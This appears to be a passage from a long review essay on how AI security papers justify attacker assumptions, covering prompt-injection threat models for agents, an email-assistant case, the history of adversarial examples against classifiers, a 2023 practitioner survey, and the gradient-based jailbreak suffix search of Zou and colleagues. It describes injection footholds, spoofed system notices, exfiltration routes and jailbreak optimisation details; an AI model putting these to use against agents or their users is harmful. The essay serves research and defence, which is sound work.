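# Attacker Assumptions in AI Security Research: How They Are Justified and How They Age

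## What an attacker assumption says and how papers defend it

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want, what they know, what they can change, what resources they have, and which parts of the system the analysis assumes can be trusted. An attacker assumption is one claim within a threat model, for instance that the attacker can send the victim an email but cannot see the victim's screen. Computer security researchers have used threat models for decades, and researchers who attack or defend AI systems adopted the practice. They need it because the same assistant can look safe or impossible to defend depending on what access and abilities the attacker is assumed to start with. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) spell out their threat model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* because people who disagree about whether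 a defence works are often disagreeing about the attacker. Assumptions also go out of date, since a claim about what an outsider can reach may be true of the product a paper studied but false of the one people use a year later.

### Agents and the text they read

A language model by itself only turns text into text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts for a user. A tool is an ordinary program with defined inputs, such as one that searches a mailbox, runs a shell command or moves money between accounts.

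*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and in similar agents. A message or a timer triggers the agent. The runtime, the conventional software around the model, collects the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, notes from memory and descriptions of the available tools, and passes them to the model with the user's request. The model writes its next step. If that step is a tool call, the runtime executes it, and the model reads all of this text again, with the result added. The loop repeats until the model finishes the task or the runtime reaches its step limit.

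Memory here means notes kept from one session to the next, usually as plain text files. Many systems also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents they search for passages to add to the model's input. OpenClaw and related systems also accept skills, which are written instructions for doing something. Users install skills from a marketplace, and they can come with third-party programs.

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page that a tool brings back as a single sequence of text. Only special markers separate these parts, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart, so a sentence in a web page can steer the model much as a sentence from the user would. An indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions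 in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. A content injector is an attacker who can only write text that the agent will later read. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to break its developer's rules.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Narisetty and colleagues recount that engineers solved it by fixing the structure of a query before any user data goes in. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same solution, which is one reason so much of the argument about agent security is about who gets to write the text an agent reads.

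### The parts of a threat model

Papers describe attackers using different sets of attributes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by goal, capability and knowledge, among other things. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses position, knowledge, goal and persistence. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses goals, knowledge and capabilities, and also lists assumptions about the system itself. Most of these attributes and assumptions fit under five headings: goal, knowledge, control, budget and trusted components.

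The attacker goals in the NIST taxonomy are broad: disrupt the service, make it misbehave, extract private information, or get round restrictions on its use. Experiments need a goal that a program can check, so they usually test something narrower. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), the attacker wins if the model reveals a planted secret, prints a particular token or selects a forbidden action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of injection. Some need a tool that the user's task never called for, as when a request for a summary ends in a payment. Others only change the details of a call that the user did want, such as what the agent publishes. Removing unneeded tools stops the payment but not the altered post. The paper excludes attacks that only affect text, such as a slanted paper review.

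Papers usually describe an attacker's knowledge on a scale from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker sees the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker only sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes with probabilities. This scale leaves out a lot for agents. Hofer and colleagues treat access to the model and knowledge of the particular case as independent. An attacker may know the user's exact request and the files present, or only that the agent handles email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal treatment, distinguishes an attacker who sees which tool calls go through from one who also sees when each step happens, for example by timing the agent's replies.

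Control covers what the attacker can change. NIST lists training data, queries, the model itself, and the resources the model takes in at run time. A content injector controls only the run-time resources. *AgentSecBench* makes the typical assumption that the attacker can write or influence retrieved content and tool outputs, but cannot edit the system prompt, the defence code or the scoring code.

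Budget is the part of an attacker assumption most easily left out. Neither the NIST scheme nor the one by Siu and colleagues has a heading for it, and the survey's "persistence", which separates a single interaction from a long campaign, only comes close. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls its attacker computationally bounded, which rules out almost nobody. But results depend heavily on the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for injection attacks on one of its earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker's goal is met, was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% with ten attempts and more than 99% with a hundred.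 So repetition helps the attacker greatly, though it seems to keep failing on some test cases. A paper that reports only the single-attempt figure in effect assumes an attacker who tries once.

Trusted components are the parts that the analysis assumes work as designed, and its guarantees don't cover them. Narisetty and colleagues trust the system prompt and the user's own input, and distrust everything else, including memory and the outputs of other agents. They note that someone can trick a user into pasting in a stranger's text, which is then wrongly labeled as trusted from the start.

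### Three attackers from 2026

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) is a position paper about agents on high-performance computing clusters, the large shared machines on which scientists run simulations. It sets out a threat model and a plan for a benchmark called TaskBound, but reports no attack results. The agent works under its user's account. The attacker has no administrator ("root") access, does not modify the model's weights, and can only influence what the agent reads, executes or receives in the normal course of work. Li divides that influence into five footholds, C1 to C5. The cluster examples are Li's, and the last column translates them to an office email assistant.

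| Foothold | On a cluster | In an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| C1: write or influence a document the agent will read | simulation log, README, result file | the body of an email |
| C2: influence output around the job scheduler | error output, accounting note | a delivery-failure notice |
| C3: control a tool's description or output | build helper, tool server | a contact-lookup add-on |
| C4: write to shared state | scratch space, cache | a shared folder |
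| C5: control or hijack another agent | message or file from a peer | a request from a scheduling agent |

Some footholds are harder to gain than others. Anyone who contributes a results file may have C1, whereas C5 usually requires an earlier successful attack on another agent. A paper that assumes C5 should therefore explain how the attacker gained it.

Pirch and colleagues also assume an attacker who works from outside, through the agent's communication channels or through skills, files and websites that the agent consumes. But this attacker knows much more: the full source code and the default configuration, down to log paths and tool names. The attacker has no direct access to the host computer, its local files or its hardware. Pirch and colleagues leave the web management page out of scope and assume that the initial pairing between user and agent is secure. They treat the language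 model as completely untrusted, as an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing message.

*Taming OpenClaw*, by Deng and colleagues, first lists what it trusts: the agent kernel (the core that handles memory, planning and execution), the hardware, the host operating system, standard cryptography, the servers that run the model and the model's weights. It then allows three attackers: one who plants content, one who distributes tampered plugins or packages, and, where several customers share an installation, a malicious customer who tries to escape from their own compartment. It excludes hardware side channels, network flooding and social engineering outside the system.

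The two papers' assumptions about the language model can both hold for one system. One paper trusts the weights, in that it assumes nobody has tampered with them. The other distrusts the model because it expects even untampered weights to produce harmful output when given hostile text. Their assumptions about the kernel are harder to reconcile. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all four enforce file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. They also report that in many agents of this type, the model, core, tools and memory share one trust domain. Under those conditions, a hijacked model may be able to reach the code that is supposed to restrain it. Assuming a trusted kernel is a reasonable way to limit a study, but it looks doubtful as a description of OpenClaw.

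Li names the attacker's foothold carefully, arguing that an attack that begins with unauthorised file or administrator access demonstrates a conventional access-control failure and shows nothing specific to agents. Suppose a scientist who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. A poisoned log leads the agent to read B's files, and the operating system records only permitted activity by a legitimate member. An attacker who could only write a line in a log has now reached data that was closed to them, because the agent acted with the scientist's permissions. An administrator could have opened the files directly. The useful test is whether the attacker could still do the same thing without the agent.

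Li's example also shows why ordinary permissions don't address the problem. Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), an AI company's submission to NIST, observes that desktop systems give people broad access on the assumption that most will act in good faith. An agent gets the same access, but strangers can write some of the input it acts on.

An attack that requires administrator access can still do real damage and reveal that a machine is badly protected. The argument about administrators also applies to only some of the studies in which the attacker changes the agent's stored notes. It applies if the attacker edits the memory file on disk, but not if the agent wrote the false note itself after reading a web page, because the attacker then needed no special access and the result is about agents.

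### The reasons papers give

The oldest reason for assuming a powerful attacker is that a defense should hold in the worst case. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system". Hofer and colleagues use the principle to justify assuming that their attacker knows the agent's prompt templates, tool-calling conventions and tool schemas (the formal descriptions of each tool's inputs). Pirch and colleagues cite the equivalent custom in operating-system security.

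If a defence survives an attacker who knows its design, it should also survive one with the same powers and less knowledge. Such a test cannot show that an attack is likely. He and colleagues describe a "realistic" attacker, who doesn't know the agent, the defence or the user's task, and an "adaptive" one, who knows all three, watches how the defence responds and designs attacks against it. They call the adaptive attacker unlikely and use it as a stress test. In that test, their defence let through 6.6% of attacks on the model Gemini 2.5, while rival defences let through between 29.5% and 82.0%. These figures show how the defences rank under the stress test, but they don't predict how often an email user will lose data.

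Two further cautions apply to the worst case. The first is that Kerckhoffs's principle assumes the attacker knows a system's design but not its key, and an agent has no obvious key. A user's particular request is not part of the design, nor is a random string that the runtime picks for each session, so a paper that assumes the attacker knows these needs another argument. The system prompt is closer to design, so the principle does not support a defence that depends on hiding it. The second caution is that strong access does not guarantee a strong attack. Hofer and colleagues tried a gradient-based method with full white-box access on a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and succeeded in 24.1% of attempts. A method that used only queries, with a second language model proposing and refining the text, succeeded in 45.2%. They attribute the weaker white-box result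 to the instability of the gradient search under a reasonable computing budget. Testing a defence only against the white-box attack would have missed the more effective one.

Some papers defend an assumption about access by pointing out that someone has already got in this way. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a public contest around an email assistant, and they justify the choice of email by saying that injections delivered this way have worked against real applications. As an example they cite CVE-2025-32711, a public vulnerability record that Microsoft issued for an injection that arrived by email. Deng and colleagues likewise base their attacker model on published vulnerabilities and audits. Such evidence establishes that a channel exists, but it gives little indication of how many deployments share it and none of whether the attacker would also know the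 system prompt. It can also become outdated when the vendor changes the product.

Arguments about effort and motive are meant to show that an attack is worth somebody's while. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) stresses that its attacks, which make agents install malware, need minimal technical expertise. In tests of 63 real email applications, *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first successful hijack took fewer than two attempts on average. When an attack takes little skill or effort, more people could carry it out, but this doesn't show that any of them will. The figure from Wu and colleagues also leaves out the time the research team spent developing the method, so it is closer to the effort of attacking one more victim than to the effort of attacking the first.

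Some papers justify an attacker assumption by precedent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci and colleagues write that they follow "the standard threat model" when they let the attacker add text to a retrieval store. Narisetty and colleagues also call their threat model standard, but their attacker knows the whole design, including any defence in use, while the attacker in *The Dark Side of LLMs* has no access to the model's internals or the retrieval method. Following precedent makes results comparable if the papers share the same detailed assumptions, but it does not show that those assumptions hold for a system the earlier authors never saw. Lupinacci and colleagues also give some direct support for their assumption, noting that a third party may host the store or that nobody may check what goes into it.

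Experimental convenience is probably one of the most common reasons for an attacker assumption, though papers state it least often. *DefenseComposer* (2026), which tests stacks of several defences, uses fixed attack texts for its main comparison so that every stack faces the same content, and builds separate attacks that take the defences into account. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins some of its tests with the agent's memory already contaminated. Its defence reduced the success rate for contaminated memory to 6.7%, but that is the chance of harm once a note has been planted. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is that figure multiplied by the chance of planting the note, which the experiment doesn't measure. Assumptions chosen for convenience are fine for comparing two defences on equal terms, but the resulting percentages are not estimates of the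 risk to a user.

### An email agent with two tools

The assumptions are easier to judge against a concrete system, such as an office assistant that can only search its user's mailbox and send messages. The outside attacker that Wu and colleagues describe for this system knows the victim's address and can send email to it, but has not broken into the device, the account, the mail server or the agent.

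An outside attacker can write the subject and body of a message, but the agent still has to find it. In the easier levels of the *LLMail-Inject* contest, the attacker's email always reached the model because the user asked for a summary of the most recent messages. In the harder levels, the user asked about a topic, and the email had to rank among the ten most relevant in the mailbox to reach the model.

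The outsider knows mostly public information: the address, perhaps the product, and how its advertised defences work in general. They do not know the user's current request or the other messages in the mailbox. They may know the tools' names if the agent is open-source. Abdelnabi and colleagues explained the retrieval set-up and the defences to their contestants but withheld the system prompt, the exact tool names and the delimiters that one defence wraps around untrusted text.

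The contest closely matches the outsider in what the attacker can write, but it makes repeated attempts far easier. The outsider can send many messages but learns of a success only if something comes back, such as an email that the agent was never meant to send. Contestants got feedback on each stage of every submission and faced no penalty for failure, and 839 of them made 461,640 attempts. The organisers defend this as a test of motivated and knowledgeable attackers, which is the worst-case argument again.

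The possible damage depends on the agent's permissions. With these two tools, an attacker can try to find private messages and send them out. How often that works also depends on the attacker's skill, which is rarely part of a threat model. Wu and colleagues ran controlled trials in which the attacker's access stayed the same. Older template attacks succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of cases, while messages that imitated notices from the mail system itself, in effect foothold C2, succeeded in 73.54%.

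If the company also connects a shared folder so that the agent can search project documents, the assumption about control fails, because email is no longer the only way in. Anyone who can edit the folder can write to the agent, including someone who has stolen a contractor's or partner's account. The text bypasses the mail filter and stays in the folder until the agent reads it. A scope exclusion also starts to matter. He and colleagues set aside cases in which the user tells the agent to carry out whatever a file lists, since an attacker who can edit the file then needs no trick. This exclusion matters little for an assistant that reads only mail, but it leaves out an everyday request in an office that keeps its to-do lists in shared documents.

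Suppose instead that the folder stays disconnected and the company adds a tool for opening web pages. An attack could now do more damage, because the agent can leak information through the addresses it requests. The outsider may also no longer be blind. If an email gets the agent to open a page on the attacker's server, the attacker can see from the server's log that the message got through and build on it in the next attempt. If an outside company supplies the tool, its description and output are also text that someone else writes, which is foothold C3. A threat model that assumes the tools are fixed and trusted, as *DefenseComposer* does for the sake of comparison, would not cover any of these changes.

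Adding a second agent breaks a different assumption, that an attacker can reach only the agents that read outside content. If the email agent can hand requests to a scheduling agent that never reads outside mail, an attacker's text can still reach the scheduling agent through those requests. Lupinacci and colleagues tested such an arrangement with 18 language models. Fifteen carried out a malicious command that came from a poisoned document, and all 18 did so when another agent passed it on. The trust labels that Narisetty and colleagues use rule out the assumption that the scheduling agent is out of reach, because they class the output of other agents as untrusted.

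### Four possible verdicts

An assumption is sound when it matches what attackers of a given system can do, as far as the evidence shows. It is too generous when it grants something that real attackers lack, such as a score after every failed email, and too strict when it leaves out something they have. Which error does more harm depends on the claim. An overly generous assumption makes an attack look more practical than it is, but in a test of a defence it errs on the side of caution. An overly strict one makes the defence look stronger than it is, and the flaw may stay hidden until somebody uses the ability it left out. An assumption that was right about the product studied can also become wrong when the product changes.

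Whether an attacker assumption is reasonable depends on the deployment. Assuming that the attacker does not know the tool names is defensible for a closed commercial assistant but too strict for OpenClaw, whose code anyone can read. Assuming that outsiders can reach the agent only by email is sound for the assistant with two tools. The same assumption would have been too strict for an assistant that could already search a shared folder when the paper was published. If folder search was added later, the assumption no longer describes the system, and success rates measured under it apply only to the older version.

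## Assumptions inherited from research on classifiers, 2004 to 2023

Several attacker assumptions in papers on language models predate those models and come from research on classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate email. People were already trying to fool spam filters when researchers began to study the problem, so the earliest papers could base their assumptions on real attackers.

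### Spammers with a word budget

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that adds up the evidence from each word and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer alters the message until the total drops below the threshold. Each alteration lowers the spammer's payoff, and the spammer gives up if every successful disguise would lower it by more than a delivered message is worth. In the main experiments a delivered message was worth 20 units and each added word subtracted one, so the spammer would add at most 20 words.

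Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter, including the weight it gave to each word. This assumption is standard in game theory. They admitted that it was unlikely to hold in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess about the other. They also assumed that the spammer could not tamper with the training data. On one collection of email, with the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter designed to expect the attack missed only 93. But its designers knew the spammer's costs and strategy exactly, so this result is evidence only about spammers who behave as the model predicts.

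A year later, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called perfect knowledge of the filter "unrealistic" and assumed instead that the attacker learns by experiment. The attacker opens a test account behind the same filter, sends messages to it and watches which ones get through. The attacker starts with one spam message, one legitimate message and a list of English words. Lowd and Meek simulated this against two kinds of filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Depending on the filter and the word list, the median successful run changed 10 to 34 words and took 9,000 to 261,000 queries. These medians exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point.

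Knowledge and queries could partly replace each other. Against naive Bayes, an attacker with a list of 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median fell to 25,000, but disguising a message took 34 words instead of 23. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and expected that a practical attacker could use far fewer queries. They didn't examine whether a mail provider would tolerate thousands of probing messages to one account.

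*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, recounts that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where word-based filters could not detect it. When filters began reading text in images, spammers added visual noise. The two early papers assumed that attackers could only change words. They therefore probably overestimated what a spammer knew or could query, and underestimated what a spammer could send.

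### Images and the limit on perturbation size

Szegedy and colleagues changed the direction of the field by showing that a neural network could mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Biggio and Roli date the surge of interest to 2014 and complain that many newcomers rediscovered what earlier researchers already knew. The newcomers also assumed a different attacker, who receives an image that the model classifies correctly and may change it only slightly.

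Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition. An altered input x′ counts as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original, D measures the difference between the two and ε is a small number. For images, a common choice of D is the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

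Within that limit, the attacker looks for the change that maximises the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. A white-box attacker uses the gradient to make a small change that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit, and repeats.

The size limit was convenient mainly because it kept the correct label fixed. A cat with imperceptibly altered pixels is still a cat, so a program could generate and score thousands of attacks without anyone checking them. It also gave researchers a single number to compare, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly at a given ε. White-box access was convenient as well. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes its popularity to the stronger attacks it allows, which make measurements more accurate, and to the habit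 of publishing the code of new defences and models. None of these reasons is about who might attack an image classifier. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls the resulting threat model "standard" and finds it unclear how it applies to real deployments.

### What an attacker should be granted

By 2018 researchers were publishing many defences under these rules, and most failed soon afterwards. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers. Six of the nine assumed the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

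Seven of the nine defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They left the attacker's search with no useful slope to follow, but images that fooled the model still existed. One defence converted each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. This conversion jumps in steps, so it has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but substituted a smooth approximation of the conversion when they computed the gradient. In its original evaluation, this defence on its own had 50% accuracy under attack, and the new attack reduced that to zero. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. They kept to each paper's own threat model, so the defenders could not object that the attacker had extra powers.

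Athalye and colleagues advised replacing loose words such as "grey-box" with a statement of whether the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights, its training algorithm, its training data and any random choices made at run time. If the weights are secret, a paper should also say whether the attacker can send queries and what comes back. They thought any compelling threat model should grant at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. This minimum leaves out the weights, so it gives the attacker less than the white-box access in their own tests.

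They also said defenders should not assume that an attacker has little computing power. They considered a defence that takes ten seconds to break no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right for computing on the attacker's own machine, where nine extra seconds make almost no difference. It is less clearly right for queries to someone else's system, because the owner can count them and cut the attacker off.

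### Whether anyone needs a small perturbation

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who the image attacker was supposed to be. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences and compared them with situations in which someone might actually want to fool a classifier.

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what each is free to submit. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector has to preserve the content, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. Malware authors can write any program that still does its job. A thief with a stolen phone can show the face-recognition camera anything. An attacker who must avoid suspicion, such as someone wearing a disguise in front of security guards, only needs to look normal to people who never saw the original. In the strictest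 category, the attacker is given a particular input and may make only indistinguishable changes to it. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real example of this category, though it was the closest match to the rules that most papers used.

The example those papers cited most often was a subtly altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could just knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs already get knocked over, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

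The size limit also matches human perception poorly. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible, but it counts as a large change under the usual measures. The leading defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had survived many attacks within its size limit. When Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change background pixels freely while leaving the digit readable, the defence failed on every image. They also tried drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which needed no access to the model's weights and found an error after a median of six queries. MNIST is a very simple test, but the result is still damaging because years of work on one attacker had produced a defence that gave no protection against a less restricted one.

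An even simpler attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences raised the ordinary error rate, which made this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, who helped pioneer the small-perturbation metric, disagreed with his co-authors on the paper about how much this matters. He thought it mattered more whether an attacker can easily find errors and repeat them, and he defended small perturbations as basic research that might later help security. According to the paper, he and his earlier collaborators had meant them as a toy problem, chosen because it was easy to evaluate. They had hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but this mostly had not happened.

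Gilmer and colleagues recommended that any paper claiming to improve security justify its rules with at least one real system. Other work on small perturbations could continue as machine-learning research, without the security claim.

### The attacker as a measuring instrument

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, conceded much of this the following year. They called the size-limited threat model "highly limited" and agreed that it does not perfectly match real threats. They also doubted the stop-sign story, because few people stand to make money by crashing self-driving cars.

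But they argued that, besides helping to stop real attackers, studying attacks is also a way to measure how a system behaves in the worst case. Suppose a system fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search might find it. Such a study uses the attacker to measure the defence, and the result holds whether or not anyone would ever carry out the attack. On this view, it is no objection that criminals don't behave this way, because the study isn't a prediction of their behaviour.

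I think this reply succeeds for papers that claim only to measure robustness. But Carlini and colleagues also claim that a model which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic threat models. That follows if the realistic attacker can do everything the small-perturbation attacker can. But someone who holds a printed sign up to a camera cannot set individual pixels, and someone who gets no feedback may never find out which pixels to change. Failure under the standard rules shows that a weakness exists, but it takes a further argument to show that a particular attacker can exploit it.

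The same paper set two rules that later authors often repeat. The first is that a defence may keep something secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. The second is that researchers must test every defence against adaptive attacks, because there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

### Evidence about real attackers

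In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for sophisticated attackers outside the research literature. They argued that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff had therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial machine learning.

In a February 2023 presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data from its working detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing samples. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old evasion techniques.

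This evidence has a gap because the sample contained only pages that the detector found doubtful and passed to human experts. A highly effective gradient-based attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues' own answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The other two cases are Facebook's spam detection and a 2021 phishing contest. Facebook passes events through several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including ones that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The verdict is also delayed, so an attacker gets little of the instant feedback that query-based attacks in papers depend on. In the contest, teams tried to get phishing pages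 past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their expertise in phishing. The winners' attack was more efficient by the usual measure, the number of queries, but that measure leaves out the time people spent.

Published research had mostly ignored the money and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of the 88, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. The team wanted threat models to describe whole systems and to include the money and effort an attack requires. They also saw value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers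 are more common. That contradicts Carlini and colleagues' rule, but the two groups want different things from a defence. If an expert could beat a cheap spam filter, it would be wrong to call the filter robust, but it is still worth installing if it stops unsophisticated spammers.

The argument over gradient-based attackers has continued in specialised fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, still cites the lack of evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to such criticism by adding an attacker who picks changes at random. This attacker otherwise follows much the same search as the gradient-based one, so the concession is fairly small.

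### A survey of what outsiders can reach

Evidence about attackers does not show how much access they could get if they tried. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked people who build AI systems about this. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners filled in an anonymous 43-question questionnaire, and 201 answered every question. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and did not pay them. About half had models in production, and Europeans and North Americans were overrepresented.

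The survey covered the six most studied attacks. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents who said third parties had the access each attack needs.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access available |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | alters training data to make the model less accurate | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | alters training data so that a chosen pattern later triggers an error | 4.7% |
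| Evasion | alters an input so that the model misclassifies it | 4.1% white-box, 34.6% black-box |
| Model stealing | copies a model by querying it | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | works out whether a record was in the training data | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | works out properties of the training data from the weights | 4.8% |

All six attacks were possible somewhere, but white-box evasion, the standard case in image research, was among the rarest. Many systems did not allow even the minimum access that Athalye and colleagues proposed, as 48.1% of respondents said that outsiders could not query their model.

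Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assumed attackers had too much access, especially to data and queries. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Grosse and colleagues asked survey respondents how much of their training data came from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Some 30% used no public data, another 20% used less than a tenth, and at most 11% used between 10% and 30%. Up to 30% used more than that, so the assumption was wrong for most systems and may have understated the attacker's access to some. Nearly half of the respondents also fine-tuned models from somebody else, which could already contain a backdoor. Research on poisoning language models has since reopened the question of how much data an attacker needs.

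The results for queries were similar. About 37% of respondents allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of 11 black-box evasion papers needed. An attack that takes 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, and Grosse and colleagues calculate that about 29% of the systems allowed at least 100. At most 17% would have allowed the 2005 spam study's 261,000 queries.

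The survey measured access as practitioners understood it, so it missed any routes they didn't know about. It did not measure how often anyone attacks, and it left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Its figures describe the classifiers and other models that companies ran in 2023 and may not apply to chatbots or agents.

### What language-model research took over

Researchers who turned to language models reused both justifications. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) argues for studying adversarial examples because real adversaries exist and because attacks reveal worst-case behaviour. The self-driving car example appears again, this time as a case worth studying even if nobody would try to crash the car.

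AI security research also inherited white-box testing and the demand for adaptive attacks from research on classifiers. It kept the habit of measuring the resources an attack needs in queries or computing and leaving out human effort, as Wu and colleagues did in their tests on email applications. Many papers also continued to test models without the filters, permissions and delays that surround them in products.

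The limit on perturbation size fits attacks on agents much less well. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* still lists perturbation budgets among the constraints on an attacker, but someone who attacks an agent by email writes the whole message and, like the image spammers of 2005, has no original to stay close to. The message has to reach the model and perhaps get past a filter or a person, so this attacker resembles the less restricted ones that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study.

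Whether it is reasonable to assume query access now depends on the attacker. Anyone can query a public chatbot, so the assumption is sound for a user attempting a jailbreak. A content injector who targets somebody else's agent usually sees no reply. They can still practise if they can run the same agent themselves, much as the spammer in Lowd and Meek practised on a test account.

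## Access to the model and its training data, 2023 to 2026

Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its weights secret, so papers tend to treat the model as a black box that gradient-based attacks cannot reach. Researchers have since found several ways around this secrecy, and providers have blocked some of them. Papers on data poisoning have often assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make models trained on more data harder to poison. This assumption has proved less reliable than the first, because in the largest experiments so far, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share.

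### Practising on open-weight models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that an attacker can do the gradient work on a different model. Their attacker is a user who wants a closed chatbot to answer a harmful request. The attacker downloads open-weight models, in this case versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, and searches for a suffix of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to add to the end of the request. The search tries to find the suffix s that minimises

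L(s) = −log p(t | x, s)

where x is the request and t is a short phrase of agreement. A model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on and answer.

The program starts from 20 placeholder tokens. At each step it uses the gradient to list 256 promising replacements for each position. It then builds 512 candidate suffixes, each with one token swapped for a replacement from the list, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It stops after 500 steps.

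One suffix for one request and one model therefore takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 loss calculations, plus a gradient calculation at each step. Zou and colleagues wanted suffixes that work on many requests and many models, so they optimised over 25 requests and up to four models at once. The upper limit is then 256,000 × 25 × 4 = 25.6 million loss calculations. The real number was lower because the program adds a request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones.

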